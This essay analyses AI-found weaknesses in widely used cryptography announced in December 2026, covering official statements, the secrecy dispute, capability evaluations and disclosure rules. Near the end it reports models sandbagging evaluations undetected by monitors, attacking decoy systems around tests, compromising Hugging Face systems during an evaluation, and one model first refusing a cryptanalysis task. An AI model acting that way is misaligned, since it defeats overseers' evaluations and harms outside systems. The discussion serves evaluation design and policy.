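The companies that found the weaknesses US officials first mentioned on 2 December 2026 have not published an attack or named the algorithms. Almost nobody else can therefore test the findings, whereas anyone with a large server can test the attack on HAWK. The findings may still matter more than the July results because they concern cryptography that people rely on now. HAWK was never deployed, and the attack on AES works only on a version with three fewer rounds than the full cipher.

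### From 2 to 5 December

In the first announcement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but called for a quick upgrade of the country's digital infrastructure.

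The same day, the NSA issued its own press release and technical guidance, urging the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems (the government's most sensitive classified and military networks) to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods it does not approve, including some that secure websites, software and cryptocurrencies, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice.

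Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days earlier, and it was unclear whether the warning referred to them. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic, remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and wanted organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to them. It also promised earlier dates for retiring the older standards. The statement did little to settle the question. As Soghoian points out, NIST named no algorithms, and its statement of confidence seems to concern the lattice papers, not the secret findings.

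Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was clearer. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the same day that there had been a new and valid discovery concerning other algorithms now in use. He called it "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

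On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government, and that these discoveries led to the announcement of 2 December. They said the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses. Both companies are moving up the replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish their critical systems sooner.

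### What remains secret

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which algorithms are weaker than people thought? | Some that protect the internet today, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| How many bits of security have they lost? | None given |
| What would an attack cost? | None given |
| Would it need a quantum computer? | None given |
| Has anyone run it at full size? | None given |
| How did the models find the weaknesses? | The companies are withholding their methods |
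| When did they find them? | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding the exact timelines |
| Did both companies find the same weaknesses? | None given |

The December statements mention that people use the algorithms, but they include none of the other facts a reader needs to judge a report of a break.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government will say whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them completely. He still reads the companies' statement as suggesting that their technology isn't close to completely breaking any modern cryptography. That goes further than the companies did, since they denied only an immediate threat to the public. A severe break that is still expensive to carry out would also fit that denial.

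An official could truthfully deny that the public faces an immediate threat whether the weakness is slight or severe. Suppose an algorithm was meant to have 128 bits of security. If the best attack now takes 2^120 steps, a million fast machines would need about 40 trillion years to recover one key. If it takes 2^80 steps, they would need about 38 years, and cryptographers would consider the algorithm unsafe to use. The first attack takes 2^40 (about a trillion) times as much work as the second.

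### Significant, but not immediate and widespread

In its own press release, the NSA wrote that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, treated this as a disagreement between the US government and the NSA. A disagreement is unlikely because the NSA also signed the joint statement and released both texts on the same day. The NSA's phrase also describes the combined threat from the AI findings and quantum computing, not the findings alone.

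The agencies' denial also covers only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, which leaves open an immediate threat to a few targets. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who maintains the encryption library of the programming language Go, suggests this reading in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He writes that an attack might be barely practical, so that few organisations could afford to run it, and might spread later if somebody improved it.

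British officials came closer to ruling out any immediate threat. Whitehouse said "there is no immediate threat", and The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that the prime minister's office considered the danger neither imminent nor pervasive. But Whitehouse was talking mainly about ordinary people. He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts because he did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security". His comments are much less reassuring for government bodies such as foreign ministries.

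The two audiences also need secrecy for very different lengths of time. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, while he does not much care whether someone can read his Amazon purchases by then.

The difference is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an organisation needs *m* years to stop using a weak algorithm, and its messages have to stay secret for *s* years after it sends them. It sends the last vulnerable message *m* years from now, and that message must stay secret until *m* + *s* years from now. If an eavesdropper who records the traffic can afford the attack in *t* years, the organisation will lose some of its secrets whenever

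*t* < *m* + *s*

In June 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the move, so *m* is about 9 for an agency that uses all its time. If the agency's secrets must last 75 years, an attack that becomes affordable within the next 84 years will do damage. A shopper whose browser switches within a year, and who wants privacy for one year after that, only has to worry about the next two years. An attack that becomes affordable in 2046 would therefore be a significant threat to the agency but not affect the shopper.

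Slow purchasing also explains some of the urgency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reported the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. A military radio might stay in service for twenty years, and if its maker built the old algorithm into the hardware, the owner would have to replace the radio to change the algorithm. The timing also has an ordinary explanation, because the NSA's existing post-quantum rules already had a deadline on 1 January, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

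Ryan Hurst, who has worked on such migrations, thinks the government is in a hurry largely because it knows how slow it is. His example in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) is DNSSEC, a system of signatures that protects the internet's address book. Federal agencies had guidance, a pilot project and a December 2009 deadline, yet nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal web domains that have not adopted it. To Hurst, the NSA's warning sounds like an instruction to get on with a job everyone already knew about.

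Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also thinks people are reading too much into the advisories, and calls the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The urgent tone is therefore weak evidence that an attack would take few resources. The NSA would have good reason to hurry its suppliers even if it would be twenty years before anyone had the resources to attack.

Britain has not changed its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. The NCSC presented the US advisory as a reason to act urgently within the existing dates. Whitehouse said those dates are not optional, though some people had treated them that way. He also said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything.

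That encouraging figure covers only encryption. Valsorda writes that post-quantum signatures are far less widely available than post-quantum key agreement. Hurst adds that installing a new trusted signing key does not protect a device that still trusts an old one, because an attacker who can forge signatures from the old key can still use them.

### Reading the NSA's list

With no official answer, specialists have searched the NSA's guidance for hints about the algorithms. The guidance tells operators to list what they use and check for anything outside two sets of approved algorithms. Its examples of what to look for include all elliptic curves except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but the examples do not include RSA.

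For systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures, the NSA suggests RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, or P-384. Valsorda thinks these might do as a stopgap, but he noticed that the NSA left out the 256-bit curves, which secure a large share of today's web connections and are meant to provide about 128 bits of security. He concluded that those curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bellovin called Valsorda's analysis the best he had seen and drew much the same conclusion.

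Hurst was less convinced, because the NSA had recommended P-384 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more in earlier guidance. He would expect both to appear whether or not anyone had found a new attack. Matishak and Martin also note that the NSA does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that it had not approved any of them for national security systems.

Hurst's objection is good. The list is evidence of a break only if the NSA would have been less likely to write it without one, and repeating a standing policy is not evidence of one. But standing policy cannot explain Valsorda's observation that the NSA now allows a widely available hybrid method, which combines a post-quantum algorithm with a 256-bit curve, after previously recommending against such combinations. This shows that the NSA is in a hurry, but it doesn't show which algorithm the agency is worried about.

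Other hints come from people who may know more than they can show. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was at first surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are newer and less studied, and so might be more vulnerable to AI. He thought the list of curves explained the advice, and later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, the best-known 256-bit curve, was broken. He stressed that he meant "broken" in the cryptographers' sense and did not know the details.

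According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the AI research had not broken RSA-2048, an RSA key size common in online finance. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that Cloudflare had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His advice doesn't necessarily contradict the Financial Times report, because he was telling people what to prepare for rather than describing what the companies had found.

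Together these accounts point to elliptic curves rather than RSA, but they may not be independent. Valsorda published his inference on 2 December, and people who spoke to Schneier or to reporters the next day could have been repeating it. No official has confirmed the inference, so it is not established.

Investors sold Bitcoin without waiting for confirmation, and its price fell sharply, although bloomingbit reported no public evidence that the findings could reveal the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. The news about RSA-2048 should not have reassured Bitcoin's owners much, because Bitcoin's signatures use an elliptic curve, not RSA.

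The dispute between Valsorda and Hurst changes little for most organisations, because both advise moving key agreement to post-quantum hybrids first and signatures as soon as possible. The dispute matters most to organisations that cannot move yet and have to choose an older algorithm in the meantime. Valsorda, who takes the more alarming view, is putting the transition ahead of all his other cryptography work, but he allows that software flaws that let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine might still matter more.

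### What testimony can establish

There is good evidence that the findings exist. Two competing companies say they made them, the US agencies confirm that AI companies reported them, and a senior British official calls the discovery valid. Two rivals and two governments would have to cooperate to invent the findings, and outsiders would probably expose the deception once they had models of similar strength.

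This support is narrower than the number of organisations suggests. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans, and it is not publicly known whether its own mathematicians checked the result. The companies say they found weaknesses "separately", but they do not say that they found the same ones. Their results help to confirm each other only if they did; otherwise, each weakness was found by only one company.

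The companies and agencies also all have reasons to exaggerate the danger. A laboratory that finds flaws in the world's cryptography looks formidable, which helps it compete for customers and investors. The US agencies opened their joint statement by praising American technological leadership, and the NSA has been pressing for post-quantum cryptography for years. Yet all of them played down the immediate danger, perhaps to prevent a panic. This makes it less likely that they invented the findings for publicity.

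The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Both knew the details when they decided to replace their own older cryptography within about seven months instead of several years. That is expensive and risky, so they probably take the weaknesses seriously. They may also have special reasons to hurry, because AI companies hold secrets that foreign intelligence agencies badly want. The NCSC, which also knows something about the discovery, saw no need to change its dates.

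None of this reveals what resources an attack would require. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They were right, but while the details are secret, the public would have no such evidence even if AI had cracked it.

Secrecy also removes a check that has worked well. Saarinen could refute the mistaken June attack on HAWK within ten days because it was public. The people who have examined the December findings may be excellent, but far more people would examine a published paper. If they have made a mistake, it is more likely to be about the resources an attack needs than about whether a weakness exists, because nobody can run the full attack and its requirements have to be projected from smaller experiments.

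Publishing digital fingerprints of the findings, as Anthropic did in April for its unreleased reports on cryptographic libraries, would have been a partial remedy, but the December statement contains none. Fingerprints would have let outsiders later check what the companies knew in December and how well their assurances matched it, though they would not have shown that the attacks work.

The existence of the findings already counts against the forecast that AI will not threaten the algorithms, no matter how many resources an attack would require. The claim that, with AI, bypassing a cipher takes far fewer resources than breaking it is harder to judge, because testing it requires a figure that nobody has published.

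### The argument over secrecy

Christopher Soghoian, who works on privacy and security policy, argued against the secrecy on 4 December, the day before the companies' statement. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had published only one short statement, and its home page did not link to it. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and would risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke.

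He worries most about what frightened people will do in the meantime. A rushed replacement of cryptography costs more than a planned one and can bring down important systems. He compares it to fixing the year 2000 bug without the years of planning and testing. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumour and speculation before the lattice papers appeared, including false claims that RSA was broken.

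Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency claims to be the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and the public knows almost nothing about its codebreaking since the Second World War. If it had found the weaknesses earlier and kept them secret, he argues, it denied everyone else time for an orderly transition. He offers no evidence that it did, and says that only people with access to classified information could tell. Whatever the answer, he objects to the government's process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it discovers. He considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography at all. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

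Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and stressed the need to move responsibly and quickly. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They do not explain why the exact dates of the discoveries have to stay secret.

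The case for withholding the methods is strong. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they commonly keep the details private until the developers have a patch, which may take a few weeks. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes years, and attackers could use a published method throughout that time. Defenders also don't need to know the method, since they would have to replace the algorithm in any case.

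Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to justify. Naming them would show hostile researchers where to look, but any foreign intelligence agency can read Valsorda's article. If his inference is right, the secrecy now mainly handicaps ordinary administrators who don't follow cryptographers' blogs and can't replace everything at once. If he is wrong, some administrators may be replacing the wrong algorithm first. A rough indication of cost would also help them, even just whether any government could afford an attack today. The companies could reasonably answer that governments could also use that information to decide whether the search is worth paying for.

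The value of keeping these weaknesses secret depends on how soon someone else finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Two companies made such findings separately, which suggests that a third could. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Schneier expects this to help for a few months, until open-source models catch up.

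## How evaluations can separate the routes

Before releasing a model, AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. They compare the results with thresholds they set in advance, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold therefore affects what a company looks for and how it responds to what it finds.

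### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

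OpenAI had warned in early August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it improved the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

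All the capability tests that OpenAI describes in its September announcement concern software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests. The two companies may have used different targets, but the threshold clearly depends on what counts as "hardened".

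Neither condition mentions cryptanalysis. A model that could decrypt a bank's traffic with little computing power would probably still qualify, because that would be a new kind of attack on a hardened target. But a model that found a way to reduce a widely used algorithm from 128 bits of security to 80 would probably meet neither condition. The world would have to replace the algorithm, but few attackers, if any, would have enough computing power to use the discovery yet.

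The wording also shapes the safeguards. OpenAI said in September that it aimed to stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws or carrying out complete attacks, which closely follows the two conditions. The safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model had blocked the CryptanalysisBench tests, but a company shouldn't have to rely on a general safeguard happening to cover cryptanalysis.

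### The case for a single score

Attackers take the easiest route, so one could argue that evaluators need only measure whether a model can reach the data. If a hospital's records are stolen and put up for sale, it matters little to the hospital whether the thief used a bug or a password. End-to-end tests also capture attacks that combine routes. A model that is mediocre at both finding bugs and using stolen credentials might still break into a network by combining a minor bug with a weak password, so separate scores could make it look safer than it is.

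This is a good argument for running end-to-end tests, which are the best guide to what an attacker could soon do with the model, but not for running only those tests. An attack is only as hard as its easiest route, so the score does not show changes in how hard the other routes are.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to get a company's data by phishing and $1 trillion to break the encryption. If a new model cuts the cost of breaking the encryption to $10 million, the cheapest attack still costs $1,000, so the end-to-end score stays the same. But an intelligence agency could afford $10 million, and might spend it to read the traffic of thousands of organisations without entering any of their networks.

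End-to-end tests also have to finish, so evaluators can't include an attack that needs years of computing. From these tests, they would learn about a weakness in an algorithm only after it could be exploited with much less computing.

### Patching and replacing

A single score also doesn't show whether to patch an implementation or replace an algorithm. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software, and organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fully fix a flaw that attackers were known to exploit. Replacing an algorithm takes far longer. Britain's highest-priority systems have until the end of 2030 to move to post-quantum cryptography, and US federal agencies have until 2035.

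Organisations can move faster if they have to, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by mid-2027. But these companies have more money and engineers than most hospitals, and the replacement standards already exist. If somebody broke a post-quantum standard, cryptographers might first have to agree on a replacement. CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, therefore recommends designing systems so their owners can quickly replace individual algorithms. It also wants NIST to standardise alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

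Exposure of past traffic only partly distinguishes a broken algorithm from a software bug, because some software bugs expose it too. The 2020 flaw in GnuTLS let an eavesdropper decrypt traffic passively, and a patch could not protect messages already recorded.

The difference is in how much traffic each kind of flaw exposes. Suppose an eavesdropper has recorded everything and can run the attack as soon as somebody discovers it. If messages must stay secret for *s* years, the flaw has existed for *a* years and the repair takes *m* years, then

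years of traffic exposed = min(*s*, *a*) + *m*

If messages must stay secret for ten years, a library flaw that has existed for four years and takes 43 days to fix exposes about 4.1 years of traffic. A broken algorithm that has been in use for 20 years and takes nine to replace exposes 19 years of traffic, because the last ten years of messages must still be secret and new ones are exposed until the replacement is complete. The library flaw also affects only people who use that library, and most library flaws do not let anyone decrypt anything.

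Evaluators should report a separate score for each route alongside the end-to-end score. A high score for exploiting software is a reason for organisations to patch faster, while a high score for cryptanalysis is a reason to start replacing algorithms and to ask what an eavesdropper may already have recorded.

### A standard form for results

Much of the confusion over the 2026 results arose because readers did not know basic facts, such as whether an attack worked on the full algorithm. A standard form would make missing facts obvious. The form below lists the cost of finding an attack separately from the cost of carrying it out. An empty cell means there is no clear public answer.

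| | HAWK | Seven-round AES | OpenSSL flaw in AES code, April 2026 | Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | December findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer defeated | Algorithm | Algorithm | Cryptographic library | | Algorithm |
| Full or weakened target | Full scheme, but run only at practice size | Weakened | Full | Simulated network with no defenders | |
| In use? | No | Only the full cipher | Yes | No | Yes |
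| Access needed | Public key | 2^105 chosen messages | Certain processors, unusual conditions | Access to the network | |
| Cost to find | About $100,000 | About $100,000 | | | |
| Cost to carry out | Hours on one server, at practice size | 2^89 steps | | Up to 100 million tokens per run | |
| Human help | Project management | Prompts not to give up | | | |
| How checked | Designers confirmed it | Small-scale tests and a projection | Maintainers reviewed it | Evaluators counted completed steps | Officials vouch for it |
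| Uplift over existing tools | 2^64 steps cut to 2^38, at practice size | 200 to 800 times faster | | | |
| Who must fix it | Designers, who withdrew the scheme | Nobody | OpenSSL's developers, then users | Owners of similar networks | Suppliers and everyone who uses the algorithms |
| Time to fix | Under two months | None needed | | | Until mid-2027 for the two companies; up to 2035 for US agencies |

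The December column doesn't give the computing needed to find an attack or to run one, and the press coverage shows why these need separate rows. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could "if they threw enough compute at it". That could mean they need more computing to find a practical attack, or that they already have one and need more computing to run it. In the second case, someone who stole their work would be much closer to reading encrypted traffic.

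The cyber-range column has no entry for the layer because AISI's published scores do not separate the routes. The library column has no figure for uplift. AISLE reported the flaw before Anthropic did, which suggests that Mythos Preview was not essential to finding it, but nobody has published a comparison with ordinary tools.

The human-help row should include the effort people spend getting the model to try. Claude at first refused to look for a new attack on AES, and an evaluator who stopped there would have recorded a failure. A model can also hide its ability. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors detecting it, although OpenAI saw this mainly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. A low cryptanalysis score is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks the ability.

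The row on checking also needs details. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, Mythos Preview recovered working signing keys for two HAWK-256 challenge keys. Even mathematical proofs about software have limits. Symbolic Software (2026) described how libcrux, a cryptographic library promoted as offering the highest level of assurance, silently produced wrong outputs on some platforms in late 2025. Its developers, CE Labs, fixed the bug without telling the public, and a security advisory appeared only because outsiders filed one. This is a critic's account, but it shows why a fix alone is not enough, because users also need to know to install it.

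Several of these entries are already common practice or have outside support. Anthropic supplied most of them when it published the HAWK and AES attacks. CIRG has also asked laboratories to report their failed searches. Without those reports, nobody can tell whether a $100,000 success followed one attempt or fifty. Using the same form for every route is a new suggestion, made because people compared these results all year without the facts they needed.

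### Separate tests for each route

Evaluators already have tests for most of the routes, but the tests have gaps.

| Route | Existing tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | CryptanalysisBench; long searches like those on HAWK and AES | No score for attacks too large to run |
| Cryptographic library | Searches of OpenSSL and other libraries | Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed |
| Other software | ExploitBench; Irregular's tests on real products | Few fully hardened targets |
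| Settings and credentials | Parts of cyber ranges | No separate scores |
| People | Phishing trials | Most stop at the click |

Anthropic plans to keep using CryptanalysisBench to track new models, so a separate test for algorithms is partly in place. Evaluators would have to distinguish design flaws from programming errors, as Fluri and colleagues did. Specialists would have to judge theoretical attacks separately, which could take weeks per attack.

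Evaluators could copy the AI Cyber Challenge and plant flaws in working library code. They could then measure what share of the flaws a model finds, which they cannot do with the searches of OpenSSL. The planted flaws should include some that cause silent failures, such as accepting a forged signature, as well as some that cause crashes.

End-to-end tests need a log of the route the model took, since models do not always take the one the evaluators had in mind. OpenAI used 20 recently disclosed flaws to test how well Astra could exploit known vulnerabilities, but Astra also found and used two unknown ones. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

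OpenAI later built decoys to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. An evaluator who recorded only whether the model got the answer could mistake an attack on the test system for success at the task.

A log should also record the routes that the model tried and abandoned. Evaluators could close one route at a time and measure how often the model still succeeds. Suppose a model takes over a simulated network in 60% of runs, in 55% when every password is strong and secret, and in only 10% when all the software is patched. The network's owner would then have reason to spend money on patching before passwords. The comparison would also show how much harder the next-best route is, which an ordinary end-to-end score does not. No published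 range test appears to report results this way.

### Thresholds for weaknesses in algorithms

A threshold for cryptanalysis should depend on the state of the target as well as the model's skill. The following levels are suggestions based on what happened in 2026.

| What the model has found | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A better attack on a weakened or proposed algorithm | HAWK, seven-round AES | Tell the designers; publish after checking |
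| A serious weakness in an algorithm in use, with an attack nobody can afford | Possibly the December findings | Tell the standards body; begin replacement; withhold the method |
| An attack on an algorithm in use that a government could afford | Possibly the December findings | As above, and protect long-lived secrets immediately |

VandeHei reports that nobody has cracked encryption, which makes it more likely that the December findings belong in the middle row. But the public can't be sure without knowing the cost.

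These levels apply only after the model has found something, which is too late to secure the computers it was running on. A company therefore also needs an earlier trigger based on the model's skill, such as requiring tighter security once it can defeat a certain share of the harder weakened algorithms in CryptanalysisBench. Any percentage would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows which score predicts a serious discovery.

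The security measures would also have to keep any cryptographic attack method secret. A company can limit the danger of a skilled hacking model by controlling who uses it. But once a model has found a cryptographic attack, a description of the method may be all a spy needs, and restricting the model no longer helps. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work for this purpose.

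### Whether laboratories should look for attacks

This danger has led some people to conclude that laboratories should stop looking for attacks, at least for now. The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI's Mark Chen had ordered his staff to do so. According to *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (Faisal, 2026), Chen warned that a breakthrough could be worse than the emergencies that had recently forced many websites to install patches. He also said that any such work should be strictly "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment.

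Reuters then reported that all three leading US laboratories had paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relayed Reuters' account that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November, both at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied. Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, so its pause evidently did not cover everything and perhaps applied only to new work.

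Shafi Goldwasser, who had defended stress-testing, made the opposite case on 4 December and objected to slowing discovery itself. She supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement the next day.

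OpenAI endorsed this view five days after the report of Chen's instruction, but the endorsement and the instruction may be compatible. "Need-to-know" suggests that some authorised work could continue, and the joint statement said that both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. OpenAI may have wanted to stop its mathematicians from finding an attack by accident while allowing a small, secure team to look for one. If so, the remaining disagreement with Goldwasser is about how many people should do this research, and how openly.

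A simple model with invented numbers helps show when looking for weaknesses is worth the risk. Suppose the world will finish replacing an algorithm in nine years if nobody reports a weakness, but in five if a laboratory finds one and warns people today. The table shows how many years of new traffic an attacker could read.

| | Attackers would find the weakness in year 3 | Attackers would find it in year 10 |
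|---|---|---|
| The laboratory does not look | 6 years | 0 years |
| It looks and keeps the method secret | 2 years | 0 years |
| It looks, and attackers steal the method after one year | 4 years | 4 years |

In this example, looking does harm only if attackers steal the method and would otherwise have taken more than five years to find it. The separate findings by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that others could succeed fairly soon, which favours looking.

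But the result depends on the warning speeding up replacement. If replacement took nine years either way, a theft after one year would give attackers eight years of traffic instead of six, and searching would have made things worse even in the left-hand column. The two companies have moved their dates forward by years, but Britain has not changed its timetable. The model also leaves out old traffic, which an early theft would expose sooner, and the chance that a search finds nothing and gives people a reason to trust the algorithm.

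Matthew Green points out that the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms, which strengthens the case for looking now. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all of the hard problems, old and new. He also mentioned "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which secure symmetric ciphers exist but public-key encryption is impossible. No replacement would be safe in that world, and even after an early discovery, defenders could do little except fall back on secret keys shared in advance.

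A company that refuses to test its model's cryptanalysis also won't know what its safeguards have to prevent. A model that is good at mathematics may be good at cryptanalysis whether or not its developer has checked, and millions of customers can ask it questions.

The best compromise is probably to begin with weakened and rejected algorithms, which reveal much of a model's skill with little risk, though a technique that works on a weakened cipher may extend to the full one. Laboratories should also look for flaws in the algorithms people rely on, because defenders most need to know about those. They should do this with a small team, on secure computers, and only after deciding what to do if they find one.

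### What to agree before a result appears

In July, Anthropic wrote that researchers should consider how to react if a model found a weakness with immediate effects on real systems, and that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer the question. By December there was still no published agreement, and the companies and agencies had to work out what to say while rumours spread.

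Mallory Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) traces the rumours that began before any announcement. Anthropic privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers in November. *Nature* published a speculative article on 26 November, and then a cryptic social media post pointed people to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement. Many took the existence of a review group as a sign of catastrophe, although its purpose was to give calm advice. Knodel would have preferred commentators to wait for the disclosure.

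People would have found it easier to wait if they had known CIRG's rules. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not specify at the time how it chose incidents, how it would publish its findings or whether it had any formal authority. The Anthropic employee who drew attention to the group had to clarify that it did not belong to Anthropic. A review group should publish its procedures during a quiet period, so that its next statement looks routine.

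The hardest thing to agree on is who learns of findings first. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA was considering rules that would let it see significant findings first and require US security clearances for sensitive work. According to Faisal, the proposals would also limit what commercial customers could do to find weaknesses in encryption. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection "No way to maintain a monopoly over math".

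There is good reason to tell the NSA early. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so it could benefit from a weakness in encryption that everyone else still relies on. If only the NSA is told at first, outsiders can't tell whether a delay protects the public or the agency's eavesdropping. Telling NIST at the same time and setting a deadline for telling the affected suppliers would reduce that conflict.

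Clearance rules could also make it harder to check results. CIRG has members in Europe and Asia, some of whom might not qualify for a US clearance. Markku-Juhani Saarinen used two commercial models to refute a mistaken attack on HAWK in ten days, and limits on such models could have prevented this. A workable rule would let outside specialists of any nationality check a finding in confidence, and would not restrict research on weakened and proposed algorithms.

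The parties should also settle what the public will learn while the method is secret. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that seemingly mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the threat. A US official then tried to calm people by telling them they didn't need to hoard food. An agreed scale would have been more useful. Without revealing how the attack works, officials could announce that no attacker has the resources to carry it out, that only a few governments do, or that criminals do. They might sometimes have to delay even this announcement, but they should agree on the longest acceptable delay before they know whose secrets are at stake.
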